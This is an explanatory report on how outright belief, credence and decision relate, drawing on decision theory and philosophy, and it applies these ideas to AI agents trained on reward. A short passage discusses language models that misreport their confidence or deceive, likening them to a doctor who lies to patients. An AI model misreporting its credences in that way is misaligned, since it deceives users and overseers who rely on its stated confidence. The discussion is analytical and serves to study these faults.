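# Stated beliefs, calibrated credences and decisions in learned AI agents

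## What are an outright belief, a credence and a decision, and how can they come apart?

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses what to do. Philosophers and decision theorists describe agents partly by their outright beliefs, credences and decisions. An agent has an outright belief when it takes a claim to be true. A credence is its degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. A decision is its choice of one action among several. In everyday life, the three match closely enough that few people distinguish them.

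Stated beliefs, confidence and decisions are less certain to agree in AI systems that developers train rather than program, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers don't write beliefs or aims into these systems. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve by some measure, and that process may have different effects on what a model states, how confident it is and what it does. A user who reads a model's answer relies on what it states, while a company that lets the same model spend money relies on what it does.

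### The terms

To believe something outright is to take it to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), this does not require reflection. People believe that they have heads, for example, though they seldom think about it. Outright belief is coarse. In the usual division, set out in *The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson, 2020), an agent can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or withhold judgement.

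An outright belief is a matter of yes, no or undecided, whereas a credence is a number that represents a degree of confidence. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. Betting is one traditional way to measure a credence. Someone whose credence that a restaurant is open is 0.75 should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. Philosophers dispute whether an outright belief is anything more than a high credence, but this report needs only the distinction above.

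Nobody can see a belief directly, and its usual public sign is an assertion, a flat statement that something is so. The logician Gottlob Frege called assertion the outward sign of a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* credits Max Black and Donald Davidson with the later proposal that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. On this account, liars also make assertions, but they falsely represent themselves as believing what they say.

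Decisions depend on desires as well as beliefs. Two people who both expect rain will make different choices about taking an umbrella if one of them likes getting wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard assumption is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values together completely determine what it chooses, though some philosophers contest this.

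Many philosophers go further and define belief by these links. On this view, called functionalism, a state is the belief that it is raining if it typically leads an agent to say so when asked and, if the agent wants to stay dry, to take an umbrella. It does not matter what the state is made of, so a trained network could have beliefs if something in it plays this role. The word "typically" causes difficulty, because if the agent's words and actions stop matching, it is no longer obvious which of them shows what it believes.

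### How expected utility ties credence to decision

The prevailing theory of rational choice has three components, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists as a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The probabilities are the agent's credences. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the credence that it will come about, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total:

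EU(action) = sum over possible states of [credence in the state × utility of the action's outcome in that state]

Outright belief appears nowhere in the formula.

Take a doctor who gives a disease a credence of 0.3. She does not believe that her patient has it, and if the patient asks she will say "I don't think so." She orders treatment anyway, because missing a real case would be nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. Put the utility of a correct call at 0, a false alarm at −1 and a missed case at −9. Then:

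- Treating has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7.
- Not treating has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−9) + 0.7 × 0 = −2.7.

Treatment wins comfortably. The credence at which the two options tie is the decision threshold. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two such thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test, one between withholding treatment and testing, the other between testing and treating at once. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation for the simpler case in which no further test is available. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H the net harm of treating someone who is not. With a credence of p in the disease, treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, and rearranging gives

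threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H).

For the doctor B/H is 9, so her threshold for treating is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Her credence of 0.3 is well above that threshold but well below what most people would need for outright belief. She is therefore being consistent when she says she doesn't believe the patient has the condition but prescribes the treatment anyway.

A person can also believe something without acting on that belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes someone who believes that a ladder is stable but still checks it before climbing, because so much depends on whether it is.

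Thresholds also change with values, even when credences don't. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the model for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If the doctor's next patient dreads the side effects and counts them double, the ratio falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 0.18. At a credence of 0.15 for both patients, the doctor should treat the first but not the second.

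### When the three stop fitting

Now change one number. The doctor reports a credence of 0.05 and still orders the treatment. On the utilities above, treating now has an expected utility of −0.95 and waiting −0.45, so she has picked the worse option by her own account. An observer who sees only the report and the prescription could suspect several things:

- She misreported. Her real credence is above 0.1 and she named a lower figure, perhaps to spare the patient a bad night.
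- She has information that the observer lacks. A blood result may have arrived after she gave the figure, or the drug may also help with some second condition.
- Her utilities are different. The threshold drops to 0.05 once a missed case costs 19 times a false alarm, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit and privately puts the ratio at 30 is behaving quite consistently.
- She made an error, in the arithmetic or through habit.

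She may also not be maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its survey of rival theories that typical individuals do not. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds look implausibly far from those seen in practice. Possible explanations, they suggest, are that people violate expected utility theory, that analysts apply the model to problems it does not suit, and that the model leaves out what patients and doctors value. So even with human decision-makers, whom a researcher can interview, a mismatch between probability and action shows that at least one of the reported credence, the assumed utilities, the assumed information and the assumed rule is wrong, but not which.

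### Calibration and discrimination

The doctor's credence of 0.3 can agree or disagree with what she says and what she prescribes. It can also be checked against the world, but this takes many patients, because a single patient either has the disease or does not. According to *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, if a model is well calibrated, 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the event. In general, confidence is calibrated if, for every level c, a fraction c of the answers held at that level is correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures miscalibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate.

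Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scale used. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo each answer the same ten questions, and that each gets six right.

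| | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 on all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.99 on the six right answers, 0.90 on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0.8 on five answers, four of them right; 0.4 on the other five, two of them right | 0 | 0.71 |

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the example of Ada to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. Her confidence figures are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a reader decide which answers to check. Ben's confidence perfectly separates his correct answers from his mistakes, but a reader who took his numbers at face value would trust all ten answers.

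Both failings matter for decisions. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* illustrates Ben's with a model that predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two groups of patients whose real risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the groups correctly, but a doctor who trusted its figures and used a treatment threshold of 10% would leave both groups untreated, even though most patients in the first group will have the event.

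When discrimination is weak, withholding doubtful answers also removes many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, the same as Cleo's. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. In the published results they reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, and even at 0.85 the model lost about 28% of its correct answers.

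A model's stated confidence can also depend on when it is asked for. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the confidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before solving mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, while the confidence it gave afterwards had an AUROC of 0.791.

Neither measure shows whether an agent is sincere. Suppose a doctor has ten patients, three of them ill, and can tell almost perfectly which three. She tells each of the ten that the chance of being ill is 30%. Her reports are perfectly calibrated, because three in ten of the people who heard "30%" are ill, but they are all insincere, because her own credence for each patient is close to 0 or 1. A colleague who trained on a ward where the disease was common sincerely reports 0.3 for patients of whom one in twenty is ill. His reports are badly calibrated, and with a treatment threshold of 0.1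 he will treat all of these patients when he should treat none. Calibration compares reports with what happens in the world, while sincerity depends on whether they match the agent's own credence, which leaves no public record.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. Given a stretch of text, it computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into token probabilities, which add up to 1 and give each token's probability of coming next.

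Developers first train the network to predict text. At each position in an enormous body of writing, they adjust its settings to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that this penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's actual probabilities gives the best expected score. This gives some reason to expect calibrated predictions at this stage, but they are predictions of text, and people write many falsehoods.

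Next comes reward training, in which the model produces answers, human judges or automatic checks of correctness score them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The model is now trained to produce text that earns reward instead of predicting the text that would come next. Lamb and colleagues note that calibration often gets worse after training on human preferences.

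If a model gives the letter B a token probability of 0.8 after a multiple-choice question, 0.8 is the probability of a piece of text and not necessarily the model's credence in B. Lamb and colleagues give the example of asking whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer, but the model spreads its probability over the two wordings. A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply is the model's verbal confidence, which need not match the token probability.

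### Different faults, different remedies

Suppose a health inspector finds three doctors who keep prescribing a drug to healthy people, and the pharmacy's records look the same for all three. Dr Adams knows that her patients are healthy but tells them that they are ill. Dr Brown sincerely tells each patient that he has a credence of 0.8 that they have a disease, but only one in ten of his patients has it. Dr Clark has accurate credences and reports them honestly, but he cares a lot about the fee he gets for prescribing the drug.

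Feedback on how often the diagnosis proves right would help Dr Brown. It would not help Dr Clark, who needs different incentives or a second signature on his prescriptions, and it might leave Dr Adams better informed but still lying. The corresponding faults in a language model are overconfidence, bad values and deception. A developer can sometimes reduce overconfidence by rescaling the model's probabilities, and Lamb and colleagues get good results from dividing all the raw scores by a single well-chosen number. Rescaling will not change a model's goals or make a deceptive model honest.

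To tell the faults apart, we need to know something about what the agent believes. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false. Yona and colleagues call a model's errors "honest mistakes" when it is genuinely confident but wrong, and think only more knowledge will fix them. A harmful act is evidence of bad values only to the extent that the agent expected the harm.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models tended to be overconfident about their own answers, right or wrong, and more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had offered the answer and as high as 60% when the model had. The model's credence may be low in both cases and misreported when the answer is its own, or the credence itself may change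 with authorship, in which case both reports are faithful but the model's judgement is faulty. Training that lowered the 60% figure would make the reported confidence more accurate in either case, but it wouldn't show whether the reporting or the credence had been corrected.

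## Is an outright belief anything more than a high credence?

The doctor whose credence in the disease was 0.3 did not believe that her patient had it. If a test had raised her credence to 0.97, she probably would have believed it. One explanation is that a belief is just a credence above some threshold. If so, anyone who knew the threshold and all of an agent's credences would also know all of its beliefs, and would learn nothing new from its unqualified assertions.

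Some philosophers hold instead that a credence is a kind of outright belief. Others think the two are separate states, neither reducible to the other. A few deny that one of them exists, but Jackson points out that if there were no beliefs, ordinary talk about what people think would be largely mistaken.

### Belief as a kind of credence

On the strictest credence-first view, believing something means having credence 1 in it. People do treat their beliefs much like certainties, since they reason from both as true. But someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny would not stake her house against a dollar on it, and by standard decision theory an agent with credence 1 should accept that bet. The view also leaves no room for being surer of one belief than of another. According to Jackson, its defenders reply that credence 1 is not the same as certainty and that credence is less closely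 tied to betting than decision theorists suppose. But a credence of 1 that doesn't affect how someone bets is hard to detect.

The more common version is the threshold view, on which belief is credence above some level short of 1. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, explain it with an analogy from the philosopher Mark Kaplan. A believer is just someone with enough confidence, as a millionaire is just someone with enough money. The view's main attraction is that it explains belief using only credences, which decision theory needs anyway. Its difficulty is that any threshold between 0.5 and 1 looks arbitrary, though two philosophers have proposed 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, as the threshold for rational belief.

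The threshold view is about what beliefs are, whereas the Lockean thesis is about what people ought to believe, and links rational belief to rational high credence. Jackson's *On the Independence of Belief and Credence* describes a jealous man, Jim, who can't shake the belief that his partner is cheating although he admits that it is improbable. The threshold view implies that Jim is misdescribing himself, because nobody could be in that state. The Lockean thesis allows that he is in it but implies that he is irrational. Someone who thinks that belief and credence are separate states can therefore accept the Lockean thesis but not the threshold view.

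Jackson distinguishes three versions of the thesis:

- Sufficiency: you ought to believe a claim if you have a rational high credence in it.
- Necessity: you ought to believe a claim only if you have a rational high credence in it.
- The traditional thesis, which combines the two.

### The lottery and the preface

Suppose "high" means at least 0.9, and a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose should be 0.99. By sufficiency, you ought to believe that it will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. Now add a closure principle: if you ought to believe one claim and ought to believe another, you ought to believe both together. Applied repeatedly to the hundred beliefs, closure implies that you ought to believe every ticket will lose. But you also ought to believe that one will win, so you ought to believe a contradiction.

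Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a larger lottery recreates it. *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (Buchak, 2014) states that, for a threshold t, any lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets causes the problem. The smallest such lottery has 11 tickets at a threshold of 0.9 and 201 at 0.995.

The preface paradox works in the other direction. A historian writes a book that makes 300 claims, each well researched and each believed with a credence of 0.99. If the possible errors are independent, her credence that all 300 are true should be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and she may well write in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. Closure implies that she ought to believe the whole book is true, but necessity implies that she ought not to, because her credence that it is true is so low.

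The lottery is a problem for sufficiency, the preface is a problem for necessity, and the traditional thesis faces both problems. Someone who keeps only necessity can say that you need not believe your ticket will lose, however likely that is. Keeping only sufficiency does not remove the contradiction in the preface case. It allows the historian to believe her whole book at a credence of 0.05, but her credence that the book contains an error is about 0.95, which is above the threshold, so she ought to believe that too.

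Many Lockeans instead give up closure, because small doubts add up. Your credence that the first ten tickets will all lose is 0.90, but for the first eleven it is 0.89, which is below the threshold. The historian's credence in her first ten claims together is about 0.904, and in her first eleven about 0.895. On this reply, a rational person does not believe the long conjunction. She then has beliefs that she knows can't all be true, which some Lockeans accept. She also can't rely on a conclusion just because it follows from many things she believes, though people often argue that way.

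A second reply lets the threshold move with the context or the stakes. When you are discussing the whole lottery, the threshold rises above 0.99, so you don't believe that any particular ticket will lose. This preserves closure and consistency. But when someone asks the historian whether her whole book is true, the threshold must rise above 0.99 too, so she stops believing each of her sentences without having learned anything new about them. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, call the view that belief is credence above a stakes-dependent threshold "pragmatic credal reductivism".

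Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, quote a case in which the stakes aren't financial. A man resists a drink at a reception but comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled on his sleeve, and he sees that his wife thinks he has relapsed. Quanbeck and Worsnip too let practical considerations shift a kind of threshold for belief, though somewhat differently.

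### The stolen phone

Buchak's best-known case does not rely on a closure principle. You return to a seminar room and find that your phone is gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there, you hardly know either of them, and your only other evidence is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Buchak argues that you still should not believe he did, because you have no evidence about him in particular. If only money were at stake, though, you should bet on Jake.

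Now suppose that men and women are equally likely to steal, and that a witness who is right 90% of the time says that Jake took the phone. Your credence is now 0.90, slightly lower than before, yet it seems reasonable to believe that he did it. If both judgements are right, a high credence is not sufficient for reasonable belief, though it may still be necessary, and the traditional thesis is false. Letting the threshold vary with the stakes does not save the thesis, because the stakes are the same in both cases.

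Buchak suggests that belief depends on how the evidence is connected to the fact. Suppose Jake is suspected of a theft. A guilty look on his face would be a result of the theft, but his being a man would not, and two sets of credences can be identical while the evidence behind them differs in this way. If so, a rise in credence can destroy a belief. Suppose Kelly, a contestant on a game show, believes that she won't win, with a credence of 0.95, because she thinks that someone who hates her will choose the winner. She then learns that the show will instead draw the winner from 100 tickets. Her credence rises to 0.99, but now she believes only that she will almost certainly not win.

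According to Buchak, belief also has a role in blame that credence can't fill. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that you stole a candy bar is mildly indignant, while someone with a credence of 0.2 that you robbed a hungry orphan withholds blame, even if the expected wrong is greater in the second case. The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that when the evidence is not merely statistical, a high credence might justify blame without a belief.

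Some Lockeans accept that statistics alone can justify believing that Jake did it. Others deny that statistics alone justify a high credence, but then it is hard to explain why you should bet that he did it. A third reply is that blaming people because of a statistic does extra moral harm, which an expected utility calculation could include. Buchak answers that a strong enough statistic would then outweigh the harm, whereas she would not blame Jake even if 99.9% of people like him stole. Her argument rests on judgements about what a reasonable person ought to believe, and a reader who thinks it reasonable to believe that Jake did it has little reason to give up the Lockean thesis. Her argument also does not settle how any actual agent forms its beliefs.

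### Credence as a kind of belief

Moon and Jackson defend the opposite reduction. On their account, for Fred to have a credence of 0.6 in rain is for him to believe outright that rain is 0.6 likely. The number belongs to what he believes, and believing is the same yes-or-no attitude as ever. (Only Moon holds this view. Jackson is a dualist who thinks that critics have dismissed it too quickly.)

Here, a claim's likelihood is roughly how well a person's evidence supports it. Fred can sensibly call 567 × 123 = 69,741 unlikely before he works it out and very likely afterwards. This likelihood can't be a frequency, because the equation isn't true only some of the time.

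The best argument for the view is that beliefs about likelihood can guide decisions just as credences do. Someone who believes that a claim is 0.7 likely will bet on it as someone with a credence of 0.7 would, and an expected utility calculation can use that belief as its input, so a second kind of state looks unnecessary.

Keith Frankish objects that animals and small children have degrees of confidence but no concept of probability. A dog that has had food from Fred twice as often as from Wilma goes to Fred first, apparently because it is more confident that he will feed it. Moon and Jackson reply that such a dog may well have a simple concept of "more likely". They suggest that similar behaviour in bees may come from a mechanism below the level of the whole animal, like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, in which case the bee has neither the belief nor the credence. This makes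 the view hard to refute, but they say that an animal would refute it if its graded behaviour came from its own mental states and it lacked even simple concepts such as "might".

In *Belief and Credence*, Jackson (2019) raises a problem about action with the example of a father who believes that the ice on a lake is solid. He also believes that there is some chance it isn't, and sensibly forbids his children to skate. If both states are simply beliefs, we need a further explanation of why he should act on the second. Decision theory explains this directly, using credences and utilities.

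### Dualism and the Bayesian challenge

Dualists, including Jackson, Buchak, Ross and Schroeder, and Jonathan Weisberg, hold that people have both outright beliefs and credences, and that neither reduces to the other. Their strongest argument is that beliefs play roles that high credences can't, such as the role Buchak thinks belief plays in blame.

Kaplan's Bayesian challenge is the main objection. If outright beliefs lead us to the same actions as credences, they are superfluous. If they lead us to different actions, we should follow the credences, which represent the evidence more accurately. The example of the doctor in the previous section seems to support this, since she could work out whether to treat without relying on any outright belief.

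The usual reply is that real agents can't calculate with credences all the time. In an example Jackson retells from Ross and Schroeder, Renzo wants to return a DVD to Canal Street and must choose between a cheap train that may not stop there and a more expensive express. He might also be mugged, or the train might crash. With 20 such independent yes-or-no possibilities, he would have about a million combinations to weigh. So he takes it for granted that most of these possibilities won't happen, and thinks only about whether the cheap train stops at Canal Street.

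Someone who thinks a belief is just a credence above some threshold could say that Renzo merely rounds his high credences up to 1. Weisberg answers that Renzo would first have to compare each credence with the threshold and then discard the remaining possibility, which is the kind of work Renzo was trying to avoid.

*Reasoning simplifying attitudes* gives a numerical example from Staffel. A woman wonders whether it will rain on a tennis match. Her credences are 0.48 that the match is in New York, 0.48 that it is in Boston and 0.04 that it is in Los Angeles. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 in New York, 0.5 in Boston and zero in Los Angeles. The full calculation gives a 0.384 chance of rain at the match. If she takes it for granted that the match is not in Los Angeles and treats the other two cities as equally likely, she gets 0.40, which is close enough for deciding whether to pack a raincoat.

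Staffel (2019), in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, is less sure that this saves work. An agent who sets aside a small possibility has to readjust her other credences, and again when she moves to a context where it matters. On one prominent account, she does this by a procedure much like conditionalization, the standard but notoriously complicated rule for updating credences on new evidence. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, agrees that the procedure is as intractable as the exact calculation and proposes a different account. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* adds that merely accepting or imagining something can also simplify reasoning, so any saving may not require belief.

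Even if the reply succeeds, it gives beliefs a purpose only in agents with limited time and memory. Jackson concedes that an ideal reasoner might have no use for beliefs on this account. Buchak's argument about blame, however, would also apply to ideal reasoners.

### Smets's two levels

The Bayesian challenge assumes that an agent makes decisions using the same credences it holds. Philippe Smets denied this. His *Decision under Uncertainty* separates a credal level, where an agent holds its beliefs, from a pignistic level, where it uses them to make decisions (*pignus* is Latin for a bet). Both levels deal in degrees, so this is a theory of two kinds of credence, not of outright belief.

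At the credal level, an agent can leave some of its confidence uncommitted. Suppose that the phone has three possible thieves, Jake, Barbara and Carl, and that the evidence puts a weight of 0.6 on Jake and leaves the other 0.4 on "one of the three". The agent's held belief is then 0.6 for Jake and 0 for each of the others. When it has to bet, it divides the uncommitted weight equally. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) gives the formula:

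BetP(A) = sum over all sets X of [(number of members X shares with A / number of members of X) × m(X)]

Here m(X) is the weight on the set X as a whole. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.73, for Jake and about 0.13 for each of the others. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that Smets wanted ordinary probabilities at this stage because an agent without them could accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money.

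The result depends on how the agent divides the possibilities. If it lists only "Jake" and "someone else", its betting probability for Jake becomes 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Smets assumed that the agent settles on a list before it bets, and the review calls the choice of list a critical design issue that people often overlook.

Agents with different held beliefs can also make the same bets. An agent that knows a coin is fair has a held belief of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, while one that knows nothing about the coin has a held belief of 0 in each, with all its weight uncommitted. Both will bet as if the probability of heads were 0.5.

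### What each view predicts

Suppose an observer can record a sincere agent's flat assertions, confidence reports and choices, and knows the agent's utilities.

| View | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is credence 1 | The agent reports 1 for whatever it asserts and accepts any odds on it | Flat assertions alongside cautious reports or bets |
| Belief is credence above a fixed threshold | Assertions begin at one level of confidence, whatever the evidence or stakes | Assertion at 0.90 but not at 0.91 |
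| The threshold moves with the stakes | The level changes with the stakes and otherwise stays put | Assertion at 0.90 but not at 0.91 when the stakes are equal |
| Credence is belief about likelihood | Confidence reports are assertions about likelihood, and bets follow them | Graded confidence in an agent with no concept of likelihood |
| Dualism | Assertions and confidence can diverge, for instance with the kind of evidence | Little: a perfect match would be awkward but not fatal |
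| Smets's two levels | Betting probabilities can differ from held confidence and change with the list of options | Bets that always equal held confidence, however the options are divided |

The Lockean thesis has no row in the table because it concerns what an agent ought to believe, so an irrational agent would not refute it. Dualism is hard to refute because, as Jackson notes, belief and credence could be separate states that always occur together. A dualist can therefore accept a perfect match between assertion and confidence. A mismatch would be more informative, since it would be some evidence against the threshold views.

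The observer would also need to control the stakes. If an agent with a confidence of 0.95 asserts something when little depends on it but not when a lot does, its threshold for belief may have risen. Jackson would say instead that the agent still has the belief but has stopped relying on it. Or the agent may only have become more careful about what it says. Buchak's two phone cases avoid this problem because the stakes and the audience stay the same and only the source of the confidence changes. An observer could give an agent many such pairs and check whether it asserts "Jake took it" after hearing from the witness but not after reading the statistic. With a language model, the observer would first have to establish that the numbers the model reports are credences.

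## Can beliefs be read off the choices of an agent trained on reward?

An observer who distrusts an agent's reports can try to infer its beliefs from its choices instead. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage worked out how to do this for people. Their methods are attractive for AI systems because they don't depend on the agent's honesty, but they require an assumption about the agent's utilities that no set of choices can confirm.

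### From preferences to numbers

Ramsey first looked for an event that the agent thinks is exactly as likely as not. Suppose Nina prefers apples to bananas and doesn't care how a coin lands. If she is indifferent between "an apple on heads, a banana on tails" and "a banana on heads, an apple on tails", her credence in heads must be 0.5.

The observer can now use the coin to measure utility. Call the banana 0 and the apple 1. If Nina would as soon have a cherry as flip the coin for an apple or a banana, the cherry is worth 0.5. If she would as soon have a plum as flip the coin for an apple or a cherry, the plum is worth 0.75. With enough comparisons like these, the observer has a scale and can measure her credence in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between a plum and a ticket that gives her an apple if it rains and a banana if it doesn't. Then her credence in rain is 0.75. In general,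 for a sure thing that she likes exactly as much as the ticket:

credence = (utility of sure thing − utility of worse prize) / (utility of better prize − utility of worse prize)

Savage's 1954 version doesn't need the coin. To find out which of two events an agent thinks is more likely, the observer offers the same prize on each and sees which bet the agent takes. Savage considered the agent's preferences between all possible acts, where an act is anything that has a definite consequence in each state of the world. He proved that if these preferences obey certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. One axiom is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. On the usual reading, described in *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021), only one set of probabilities fits the preferences,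 and the utilities are fixed except for their zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### Dutch books

Ramsey and de Finetti also argued that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation. The agent will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and 51 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one ticket returns a dollar, so the agent loses two cents whether or not the claim is true.

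A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Each bet is fair by the agent's own figures, but together they guarantee the agent a loss. De Finetti proved that an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when its figures fit some probability function. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes basing a test for language models on this result.

Safety from Dutch books has little to do with accuracy. An agent with a credence of 0.99 that a fair coin will land heads and 0.01 that it will land tails is safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Dutch book argument also assumes that an agent's credences are linked to the odds at which it bets. Smets's agent, which knows nothing about a coin, has held beliefs that don't add up to 1, but no bookmaker can exploit them because the agent doesn't bet at those figures.

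### The same choices from different credences

Suppose Olga's credence in rain is 0.5, and she minds getting wet as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If each outcome has a loss of 1, leaving the umbrella at home and taking it both have an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she is indifferent. Pavel's credence in rain is only 0.2, but he minds getting wet four times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Leaving it at home has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and taking it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so he is indifferent too.

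Betting may not distinguish Olga from Pavel either. Olga will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains. If money, like staying dry, is worth four times as much to Pavel on a wet day, he will also pay up to 50 cents.

This happens because expected utility depends only on credence multiplied by utility, state by state. If p is the agent's credence in a state and u is the utility of an outcome there, then for any other positive credence q:

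p × u = q × (p/q × u)

An observer can therefore divide the credence in each state by a constant and multiply all the utilities in that state by the same constant, and no choice will change. The constant may differ from state to state as long as the new credences add up to 1. Olga's credences and utilities become Pavel's with constants of 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for dry weather, so for Pavel getting wet is four times as bad as carrying the umbrella.

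Baccelli shows that an observer could describe every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms as thinking all states equally likely, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to utility. Even a credence of zero can't be identified from behaviour. A person who takes no precautions against earthquakes may think them impossible, or may think that nothing she had done would matter in one. Choices reveal more about an agent's desires. Within each state that affects its choices, the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between them are the same under every such description.

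The ambiguity disappears if a given outcome is equally good in every state. Then Pavel's dollar can't be worth more in the rain, so his betting price of 50 cents would show a credence of 0.5. Ramsey's method also needs this assumption, since it treats Nina's apple as worth the same in either weather. Savage's axioms don't imply this assumption. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if an agent has numerical beliefs and obeys the axioms, we can't test whether the probabilities in Savage's model are those beliefs.

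People often violate the assumption. Someone who pays a high price for health insurance may expect to fall ill, or she may just expect to need money more if she falls ill.

Reward training can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose one developer trains a delivery robot on simulated days, half of them wet, with a penalty of 1 for getting wet and 1 for carrying a cover needlessly. Another developer makes a fifth of the days wet and raises the penalty for getting wet to 4. Any strategy's expected penalty is 1.6 times as high under the second scheme as under the first. The same strategy is therefore best under both, and two perfectly trained robots could behave identically. The developers know which scheme they used, but the penalties in a training scheme are not necessarily the robot's utilities, because training selects behaviour that scores well, whatever the reason for it.

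### When the agent may be irrational

One reply is that the ordinary account, in which an outcome is worth the same in every state, best explains an agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that inference to the best explanation favours treating an expected utility representation as revealing the beliefs and desires behind an agent's preferences. This inference is reasonable for people, whose needs we largely share, but weaker for a system whose goals are unknown, because we then have to judge explanations mostly by their simplicity.

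In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a related problem, whether simplicity is enough to work out what an agent wants without knowing how rational it is. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores its actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Even an observer who knows the environment and can predict the agent perfectly cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, because for each one there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour.

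Consider Tom, who carries an umbrella on every wet day and never on a dry one. An observer could say that:

- Tom dislikes getting wet and plans well.
- He loves getting wet and always picks the option that is worst by his own lights.
- He wants only to perform, at each moment, the very action he performs.
- He wants nothing, and follows a fixed routine.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Tom's behaviour. The last two contain little else, so they are among the shortest possible. The second reverses the sign of the reward in the first and reverses the planner to match, so it is hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out the perverse second explanation, and it may favour the last two, which are empty, over the sensible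 first one.

The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting how much a sensible account of a person has to specify. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.

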